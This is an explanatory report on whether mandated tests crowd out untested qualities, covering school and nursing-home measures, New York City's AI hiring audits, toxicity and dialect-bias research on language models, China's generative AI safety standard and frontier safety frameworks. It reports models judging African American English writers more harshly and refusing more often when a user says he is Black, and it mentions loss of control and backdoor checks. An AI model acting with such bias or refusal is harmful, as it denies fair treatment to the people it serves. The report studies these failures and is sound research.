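Science and social studies scores improved on average, but much more slowly than maths and reading scores. Jacob interprets this as a shift of resources towards the subjects that counted. The averages alone don't prove that, because maths would also have improved faster if teachers had worked harder at it and taught science as before. To tell whether the policy took effort away from science, a researcher would need to know how fast science scores would have risen without it. Jacob compared Chicago with five other Midwestern cities that had no such policy, but only for maths and reading.

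The results for the weakest pupils are more suggestive. Their maths improved about as much as anyone's, but their science and social studies hardly improved, even though other pupils were getting better at both. The weakest pupils were the most likely to fail the exam, so teachers had the most reason to give them extra maths and reading in place of something else.

A survey of how Kentucky teachers spent their time provides more direct evidence. The state tested different subjects in different grades, and Koretz and Barron, whose 1998 study Jacob cites, found that elementary teachers shifted time for maths and science to the grades in which each was tested. If a fourth-grade teacher spends more hours on science because the state tests it that year, and a fifth-grade teacher spends fewer because it doesn't, the hours lost in fifth grade are displacement, though the same child may still get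 a similar amount of science over the two years.

Schools also neglected some pupils within the tested subjects. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied both the 1996 reform and No Child Left Behind, the federal law that Chicago introduced in 2002. Each reform produced noteworthy gains in reading and maths for pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not for the weakest. Schools were judged on how many pupils passed, which helps explain this pattern. Lifting a child from just below the pass mark to just above it improved a school's result, while helping a child who would still fail did not. The weakest pupils missed out on gains but didn't necessarily get worse, so schools may simply have neglected them.

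Some schools changed which pupils' scores counted towards their results. By 1998 the share of pupils in special education, many of whose scores were excluded, had risen by between 14% and 24%, depending on the grade. Jacob found the increase concentrated in the lowest-achieving schools. Reading and maths scores showed no comparable jump on a separate state exam, which carried no penalties under the Chicago policy. Pupils had improved at the particular skills the city's exam tested, such as arithmetic, and concentrated for longer in the reading test. This is closer to Goodhart's law than to displacement, because the city's scores exaggerated how much pupils had improved in maths and reading generally.

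Some evidence goes against the pessimistic view. In research summarised by Columbia Business School, the economist Randall Reback and his colleagues used national samples and found that pressure on schools from No Child Left Behind had neutral or positive effects on pupils' progress in low-stakes exams in reading, maths and science. Teachers without tenure in the grades under pressure also worked longer hours than their peers. The extra hours may explain why other learning didn't suffer, since they let teachers do more for the tested subjects without taking as much time from the rest.

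The studies offer stronger evidence that schools moved teaching time away from untested subjects than that pupils learned less in those subjects. Moving a lesson from science to maths reduces the attention science gets. But pupils who read better may learn more from the remaining science lessons, and a science score reflects both the lost teaching time and any such gain.

### Nursing-home scores

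In 2002 the US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes nationwide so families could compare them. The scores covered problems such as pain, pressure sores and the use of physical restraints. They left out many other aspects of care, and researchers disagree about what happened to those.

*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones, as the multitask model predicts when two kinds of work compete. This finding is the strongest evidence in any of these industries that a measured quality improved at the expense of an unmeasured one.

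Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, a study of patients who stay briefly in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Unreported aspects of their care mostly improved a little after public reporting began, which suggests spillover. However, the improvement came mainly in homes that did well on the reported measures, so the policy may also have widened the gap between good and bad homes.

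Both studies could be right. Care for a patient recovering from surgery differs from care for a long-term resident, and the two studies used different measures of unpublished quality. Some tasks also help with other work, while others take time from it. A nurse who regularly turns a patient to prevent pressure sores may notice an infection early, but filling in pain charts takes time away from other patients. Whether the effect is positive or negative could therefore depend on which unpublished measures a researcher picks.

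The average may also hide opposite responses. A well-run home might react to publication by training its staff and improving its records, which helps with almost everything. A home that is short of nurses might move them from one task to another. If so, the industry-wide result depends on how many homes of each type there are. Both studies also have difficulty separating the effects of publication from existing trends. Publication reached the whole country within a year, leaving few comparable American homes outside it, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

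### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Displacement was clearest where people had to divide a fixed amount of time. The school day has a set length, so an extra hour of maths takes an hour from something else. An AI developer's testing time is similarly limited in the last weeks before a launch, but less so over a year or two, when it can hire more testers.

Whether untested qualities improve also depends on how a company fixes the tested one. Toyota could brace one side of a car without touching the other. An AI developer can add a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, which improves the result of a biological weapons test but does nothing about bad medical advice. Or it could train the model to be more careful with all risky requests, which might help with both. The filter is usually quicker, so a tight deadline favours it, just as the small overlap test favoured one-sided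 fixes for cars already in production. AI companies release new models far more often than carmakers redesign cars, which gives them more chances to replace a quick fix with a better one, but also more deadlines.

The penalties in Chicago were severe, since staff could lose their jobs. American AI laws put much less pressure on companies. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties. A penalty this small probably wouldn't make a company abandon other tests it considered valuable, but bad publicity after a failed test might. Crash ratings also affect carmakers through publicity, since no law requires car buyers to read them. The comparison with cars may therefore be closer than the one with schools, at least in the United States.

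If the nursing-home results carry over to AI, spillover is more likely in well-resourced organisations and displacement in struggling ones. The main duties in the three American state laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford separate teams for required and optional tests. This is mildly reassuring, but a rich company can still run short of specialist testers or of time before a launch.

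Researchers could copy the IIHS method for AI failures they already know about. They would take models that do well on a required test, test them on a related quality that no law covers, and look for a gap. They could also run the same test on models that developers released before the law, if those are still available, to get the baseline that IIHS lacked. A gap that appeared only in the newer models would be reason to suspect displacement, but the researchers would still need to check whether the developer had reduced its own testing.

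This method can't reveal a failure that nobody has thought of. Everyone knew that cars had passenger seats and that schools taught science, so researchers knew where to look for neglect. AI developers have no complete list of the ways a model can fail. If a required test stops a company from exploring unfamiliar behaviour, the company may never discover a particular failure, and outside researchers wouldn't know to measure it either.

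## What did New York City's hiring audits measure and miss?

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is a good place to look for displacement in AI because it is clear what its audits leave out. The law requires auditors to test for bias only by sex and race or ethnicity, although American law also bans hiring discrimination by age and disability. Researchers have collected more than a hundred of these audits, but they know much less about what the same employers and vendors checked before the law.

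### How an audit works

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that followed it cover software that gives job applicants, or employees up for promotion, a score, ranking, label or recommendation. They apply only if the employer uses the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, a company that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit, but a company that gives the same software's score 30% and the interviews 35% each doesn't.

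The law also covers only jobs with a link to the city, usually an office there. It doesn't cover software that looks for people who haven't yet applied, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having the tool audited each year. Auditors can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and they can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

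An auditor normally starts with records of how the tool treated real applicants, which several employers may pool. If there are too few records for a meaningful result, the auditor may use "test data" from elsewhere. The auditor then works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool put through, and compares it with the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

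If a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat anything lower as evidence of a discriminatory effect. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, but employers take it seriously because a low ratio can lead to investigations and lawsuits.

The auditor compares the sexes, then seven categories of race and ethnicity, then combinations of the two, such as Black women or Asian men. The city's sample audit has 23 ratios for a single tool. The employer must publish a summary on its website, including the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

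Local Law 144 does not set a passing result for audits. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might be breaking other discrimination laws. Employers can be fined for using a tool without an audit, not publishing the results, or not giving notice. The fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

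### What the ratio leaves out

Take an invented employer with 400 applicants, half of them women and half of them over 40. Its software selects 140 people.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 1.0 | Yes |
| Men | 200 | 70 | 35% | 1.0 | Yes |
| Over 40 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.27 | No |
| 40 or younger | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.0 | No |

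The employer could truthfully publish a perfect result for sex while its software rejects 85% of older applicants, because the law doesn't require the last two rows. This can happen even if the auditor makes no mistakes and nobody games the test.

The audit also doesn't cover disability, religion or pregnancy. Disability would be harder to add than age because many applicants don't disclose a disability, so the auditor would have few reliable records for comparing groups.

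The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. Software that picked names at random would get a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group, but would be useless for hiring. Drawing on their work at the auditing company Eticas, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that equal ratios don't show that a model has judged anyone's qualifications accurately. They add that an audit of the model alone misses whatever happens later, such as which high scorers a manager hires.

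The required calculation can even miss bias by sex. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Say 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. A better formula would fix this, but it still wouldn't reveal age bias.

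An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. The statistical reason for this is sound, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In the city's sample audit, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But the exemption mostly affects the same few groups, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish it.

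### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about automated tools. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

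A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, or may give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It may have put the report somewhere the students didn't look. Or it may be breaking the law, through ignorance or by hiding an audit. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, since each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

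The published audits probably make the industry look better than it is. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the students' sample were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios in two categories. Wright and colleagues couldn't establish why, and the employer may just have stopped using the tool in the city. But employers have an obvious incentive to hide a bad result, because a year of daily fines comes to at most $547,500 and a discrimination suit could cost far more.

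Wagner described a similar legal risk for chemical manufacturers, but here the risk discourages companies from publishing the required test itself.

A larger collection of audits shows more low ratios. For their 2025 conference paper *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' finding, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, so the required categories picked up disparities that an overall comparison of men with women would have missed.

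Missing information makes many of the better results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and rejects another 50 whose race is unknown, its selection rate for Black applicants appears to be 50%. If all the applicants of unknown race were Black, the true rate would be 33%. Gerchick and colleagues applied this deliberately extreme assumption to each group in the audits that disclosed enough data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

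Some audits had little connection with real applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case a random-number function generated the scores. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has agreed to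 most of the changes the Comptroller recommended.

Even perfect enforcement would only have ensured that companies did the required calculations, so an inspector who checked all 32 companies against the law would have had no reason to ask about age.

### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants are now suing over some of the harms that the audits omit. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs without getting one, according to People of Color in Tech (2026). He and other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. An audit under the city's law could provide evidence on race, but it would not cover age or disability.

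The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join it as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. She later ruled that job applicants can use federal age law to challenge a tool's unequal effects without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

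A disability claim is also going ahead after a June 2026 ruling. The applicants say the tools took account of employment gaps, medical leave and other patterns that often go with conditions such as cancer and asthma, HR Dive reports. If they are right, a tool could disadvantage disabled people without recording who is disabled, and an auditor who had only the usual table of applicants and results wouldn't see it.

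On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the tools, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the group, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The hearing on the age group is set for March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

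Whatever its outcome, the case is weak evidence that the required audits displaced testing for age bias. Mobley sued five months before the city began enforcing Local Law 144, and the applicants come from across the country, while the law covers only jobs linked to New York. If Workday or its customers failed to check for age bias, the law may well not have been the cause.

### Did the law narrow anyone's search?

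Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read reported results only for the required categories. This would happen if the required tests displaced other tests, but also if the other tests were simply neglected.

The law allows auditors to cover more than the listed categories. It says that an audit "shall include but not be limited to" them, and the city's guide describes its requirements as minimums. In practice, though, it works as a closed list, because the city doesn't require auditors to measure anything else and can't penalise anyone for measuring only what is listed.

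There is some reason to think auditors would have concentrated on sex and race, and neglected age, even without the city's law. The city took its categories from a form that employers already use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The four-fifths rule, which shaped hiring audits before the city passed its law, is also about race, sex and ethnic groups. An employer that wanted a voluntary audit in 2020 would have had the data and method for sex and race ready to use, but would have had to do more work for age. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and nobody seems to have counted what voluntary audits covered.

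Interviews offer some evidence that the audits had effects beyond the required tests. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people working with the law, most of them in the auditing business. Several used the required audit to sell clients wider help, including better data management, ethics training and preparation for other laws. Two said this work was more lucrative than the audit. Another said the audits had got clients thinking about responsible use of AI more generally. Some published reports also went beyond the legal minimum by assessing how a company oversaw its tools and who was accountable for them.

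These are encouraging signs, but auditors have a commercial interest in saying that audits lead to improvements. A company can also train its staff in AI ethics without calculating an impact ratio for applicants over 40. Groves and colleagues found spillover into general attention to AI risks, but they don't report that clients began to test for age or disability bias.

Eticas's experience shows how hard it is to tell whether Local Law 144 replaced broader audits or led to audits that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The company already sold a broad auditing product that looks for bias at several stages of a system's life, including bias that works through indirect signs of a person's background. For the law, it built what Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call a "lite" version, which costs a fraction of a manual audit. If customers who would have bought the full product chose the cheaper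 one because it satisfied the law, the law replaced broader audits with narrower ones. If they would otherwise have bought nothing, it gave them a narrow audit without replacing a broader one. Some may have started with the lite version and later bought the full product. Sales records would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give any.

Some people also appear to read too much into a good result. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", and one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues document these claims, but not whether customers who read them skipped their own checks.

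The published audits could also understate how much testing employers do. An employer that privately calculated the 0.27 in the example above would not have to publish it under this law and would have a strong reason not to. So the lack of age figures on company websites doesn't show that no employer has calculated them.

Even if researchers found that Local Law 144 drew no effort away from other work, stricter laws might. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus draws effort away from other work only to the extent that it changes which work pays. Local Law 144 had little power to divert employers from other work because they could easily ignore it. Most employers in the students' sample published no audit, the fines were small, and by early 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law.

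The most useful missing evidence is probably in the auditors' files. Contracts from before 2023 would show how many clients paid for checks on age or disability, and later contracts would show whether those clients dropped them. Clients in other cities could serve as a comparison group, although national employers often use one tool everywhere and might order the New York audit for every location. Nobody has published such a comparison, so there is no good evidence on whether the law made auditors or vendors test fewer properties.

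## Do toxicity and content tests leave less visible harms unexamined?

Western companies began testing chatbots for offensive language mostly to protect their reputations, a motive that developers also mention in interviews. No law required these tests, so the companies' experience shows the effects of testing for a narrow set of failures, but not the effects of making such tests mandatory. The closest case of a legal mandate is China, where providers of public chatbots must test for a long list of forbidden content.

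In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist messages. Its successor, Zo, would discuss Christianity but not Islam, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) note in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. By 2020 researchers had a standard way to measure toxic output. They gave a model 100,000 snippets of web text, had it continue each one 25 times, and scored the results with Perspective, a program from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. "Toxic" here means roughly rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

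### What happened when developers lowered the score

Xu and colleagues tried four ways to reduce toxicity in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and all four worked. One trained the model further on inoffensive text, two steered it away from toxic words as it wrote, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in the English typical of white Americans, but by a factor of 4.3 on inoffensive tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The other method has an adjustable strength. Before steering, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for the English typical of white Americans, and at the strongest setting tested it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers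 also found that the altered models wrote worse continuations of tweets in African American English and were especially likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the examples developers use to train a program to detect toxic language. The people who label these examples often don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for those minorities appear often in the examples labeled toxic. The program therefore treats the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity, and a model adjusted to get low toxicity scores from it learns to avoid them.

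In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found the same side effect in a larger model. The unmodified model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of inoffensive prompts. Strict filtering of both the training data and the model's output cut this to 1%, and human raters agreed that the filtering methods reduced toxicity. But the strictest filter on the training data, which removed 78% of the documents, made the model worse at predicting text about women than text about men, when it had previously predicted both equally well. Its predictions also worsened more than average for text about Hispanic Americans and tweets in African American English.

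The toxicity score became less informative as filtering lowered it. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that still scored as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay". After strong filtering, human raters judged most of the high-scoring continuations inoffensive, so a developer that kept lowering the score would mainly have been removing harmless sentences.

The work on toxicity caused this harm directly. That isn't displacement, because nobody had to stop looking for dialect problems for it to happen. A developer that looked only at toxicity scores would have missed the harm, but DeepMind's own staff found it while studying toxicity. That looks more like spillover, at least among researchers, who have more time to look for other problems than a team preparing a launch.

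Newer models still handle identity words badly. For *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open-weight models, from Google and Alibaba, to complete Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user first said he was Black.

### Open and covert racism

Toxicity tests, and most early bias tests, examine what a model says openly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues looked for prejudice that no single answer would reveal. They adapted an old experiment in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and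 "I am so happy".

The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded since 1933. The same models were much more positive when asked openly about African Americans.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues also describe invented trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life and death, they sentenced 27.7% of the African American English writers to death and 22.8% of the standard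 English writers. No court decides cases this way, so the figures show only that dialect can change a model's decision.

Most of those 12 models had no training against racism, so the trials don't show what such training does. For that, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers. They scored the words that each model associated most strongly with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

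| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5, trained on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row shows a large improvement, but the change in the second row is small enough to be chance. So the training widened the gap between what the model said and how it judged people, without making the hidden prejudice worse. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways too, but the result is what one would expect if raters corrected the racism they could see.

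Attention to open racism probably didn't draw developers away from dialect prejudice. Kalluri told Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that developers seemed to have ignored this prejudice or been unaware of it. If they were unaware of it, they had no work on it to give up, so they neglected it without being drawn away. False reassurance could more plausibly draw them away. Hofmann and colleagues warn that developers, who were then testing only for open prejudice, may take a decline in it as a sign that they have solved racism in language models. They don't report a company that made this mistake.

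### Does the bias persist in newer models?

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) is the broadest retest so far, covering 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable, although the difference in hireability was statistically clear in only 14. Bias was much less uniform when a name rather than dialect signalled the writer's race.

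The way a test presents the texts also matters. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models favoured standard English when they rated each tweet alone, and favoured it more when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. An employer that asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than a test of one application at a time would show. New York's hiring audits might detect this bias because they compare outcomes by race, but a toxicity test would not.

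When the tweets appeared side by side, telling the model which dialect each was in widened the gap for two of the three models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) summarises a German study with a similar result: models had more negative associations with German dialects when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples. These findings complicate the idea that models' prejudice stays hidden whenever the subject is explicit. Perhaps developers have taught models to speak well of African Americans as a group, but not of people who use a named dialect. If so, the improvement was even narrower than the *Nature* study suggested.

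Other evidence suggests that the effect may be small in some settings. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested how strongly ten open-weight models associated dialects with words a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative words than standard American English, but the differences were only modestly larger than those produced by swapping trivial details, such as whether someone liked red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. These tests may partly detect a model's difficulty with unfamiliar text rather than stereotyping.

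Models' difficulty with dialects can do harm by itself. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took general-knowledge exam questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them in other dialects. Accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points in African American and Singaporean English.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models show less implicit bias in some cases if they reason before answering. Nearly all of the strongest models of late 2026 reason this way, and these dialect studies either left them out or came before them. Dialect bias was still widespread in models people were using in 2025 and 2026, but its size in the best current models is therefore unknown. Abdullah and Orji know of no guideline that requires anyone to test for it before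 release.

### China's list of forbidden content

In early 2024 a national standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that set the standard for the security assessment in China's Interim Measures, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A fuller national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University think tank, gives its 31 listed risks in five groups:

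| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, region of origin, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
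| Failings in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, unhelpful answers | 20 |

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of those questions, and the provider decides how to distribute the other 870. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for a check by software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

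Because the pass rate is an average, a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on age discrimination, and a sample of 1,000 includes about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%.

Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one, which covers the first two groups of risks. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions in the other, which are legitimate ones on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. The second bank is a sensible safeguard against the side effect that Xu and Welbl found in the West, because a developer can't pass by making its model avoid every mention of a minority.

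The provider normally does the testing. TC260-003 was written for providers assessing their own services, and officials could use it as a reference, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Outside testing bodies may also use the national standard. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, says services must meet the standard's thresholds when the Cyberspace Administration of China assesses them for registration. CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

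Nearly all the listed risks concern what an answer contains. The standard's content tests don't measure how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether it would evade human control, although instructions for making a weapon might count as "other content prohibited by laws" and the standard separately requires checks for hidden backdoors in the model. Covert bias would also be hard to detect with these tests, even though discrimination by region is on the list. If a model rated job applicants lower for writing in Sichuan dialect, each rating could look polite, and the problem would only show up when comparing applications that differed only in dialect.

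### Did the standard displace other tests?

The focus on content predates the standard. A 2023 draft defined illegal and unhealthy information using existing rules for online content, which listed 20 types, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the draft's prohibitions generally matched those rules. Internet companies such as Baidu and Alibaba therefore had reason to check content before they had chatbots. Both companies helped draft the national standard, as did DeepSeek and MiniMax. If they were already checking for some of what is on the list, it changed their behaviour less than its length suggests.

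The law may still be partly responsible, because the older content rules were also legal requirements. They may have shaped what Chinese companies considered safety long before TC260-003 existed. A comparison of the years before and after 2024 would miss that influence.

At first, there was also little other testing for content tests to displace. The Interim Measures took effect less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most Chinese chatbots have never operated without them. *Bench-2-CoP* found that even in August 2025, widely used benchmarks hardly covered dangers such as cyber offence. Tests for these dangers were probably absent in China in 2023 for the same reason they were rare elsewhere. The case for displacement is stronger in later years. Leading Western developers went on to write safety frameworks for such dangers before any law required them, and Chinese companies might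 have done the same sooner without a content test to pass. The standard now in force lists 31 risks, as the October 2023 draft did, although AI agents have become far more capable since then.

The required work doesn't look large enough to use up a big company's testing staff. For a text-only service, the main manual checks cover at least 1,000 answers, 600 refusal questions and 4,000 items of training data. At two minutes each, that is about 190 hours, or roughly five weeks' work for one person. Building the question banks and reviewing the data used for safety training would add to this, and important updates require a new assessment. A small company might well have to drop other testing. If Alibaba dropped other tests, a shortage of time just before a launch is a more plausible cause than a shortage of people.

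Chinese developers' publications alone can't show whether less visible harms go unexamined. The standard requires developers to tell users about a service's limitations and summarise the models behind it, but these disclosure rules don't mention test results. A company may have tested for cyberattacks or loss of control without publishing anything about it, and may publish a content score for marketing.

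A better comparison would be between developers that must pass the content test and those that don't have to. The rules apply only to services for the public, so Chinese developers that sell only to businesses or do only research are exempt. Researchers could record how many hours each developer spent testing for cyber offence before and after its first public launch, and compare the change with the trend at developers of similar size that never launched a public service. If those hours fell as a company prepared its assessment, or stopped growing while they kept rising at the other developers, the content test would be a likely cause. If neither group had ever done such tests, neglect would be a more likely explanation.

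## Does what frontier developers test follow the law?

The leading Western developers tested their models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks before any law required it, so the law can't have started those tests. But if developers follow official priorities, their testing should shift when those priorities change. In 2025 the EU made harmful manipulation a compulsory subject, the US government began to demand political neutrality from the language models it buys, and government institutes in Britain and the United States dropped fairness from their work. Developers' testing did shift on manipulation and probably on political bias, but they had begun to publish less about other kinds of bias before the institutes dropped fairness.

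### The companies' own lists

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had kept this promise against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, since airlines have had decades to develop practices that AI companies are only starting on.

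Nine of the twelve companies tracked between two and four areas of risk, mostly chosen from the four that the EU's Code makes compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. Few companies explained what they left out, but Cohere said it excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on how likely these risks are too immature.

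No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that weren't already on its list. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi company G42 suggested that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a process meant to find a new category. A few companies did better on watching for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50%, Meta for planning regular exercises and workshops to identify new threats, but nine companies scored 10% or less.

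Stelling and colleagues score only what a company's current framework commits it to, so Anthropic's 2022 description of open-ended red-teaming does not count. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was more generous when it compared five of the frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI run adversarial tests and pay outsiders who report faults, both of which can reveal unknown problems, and that Google DeepMind had promised to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas.

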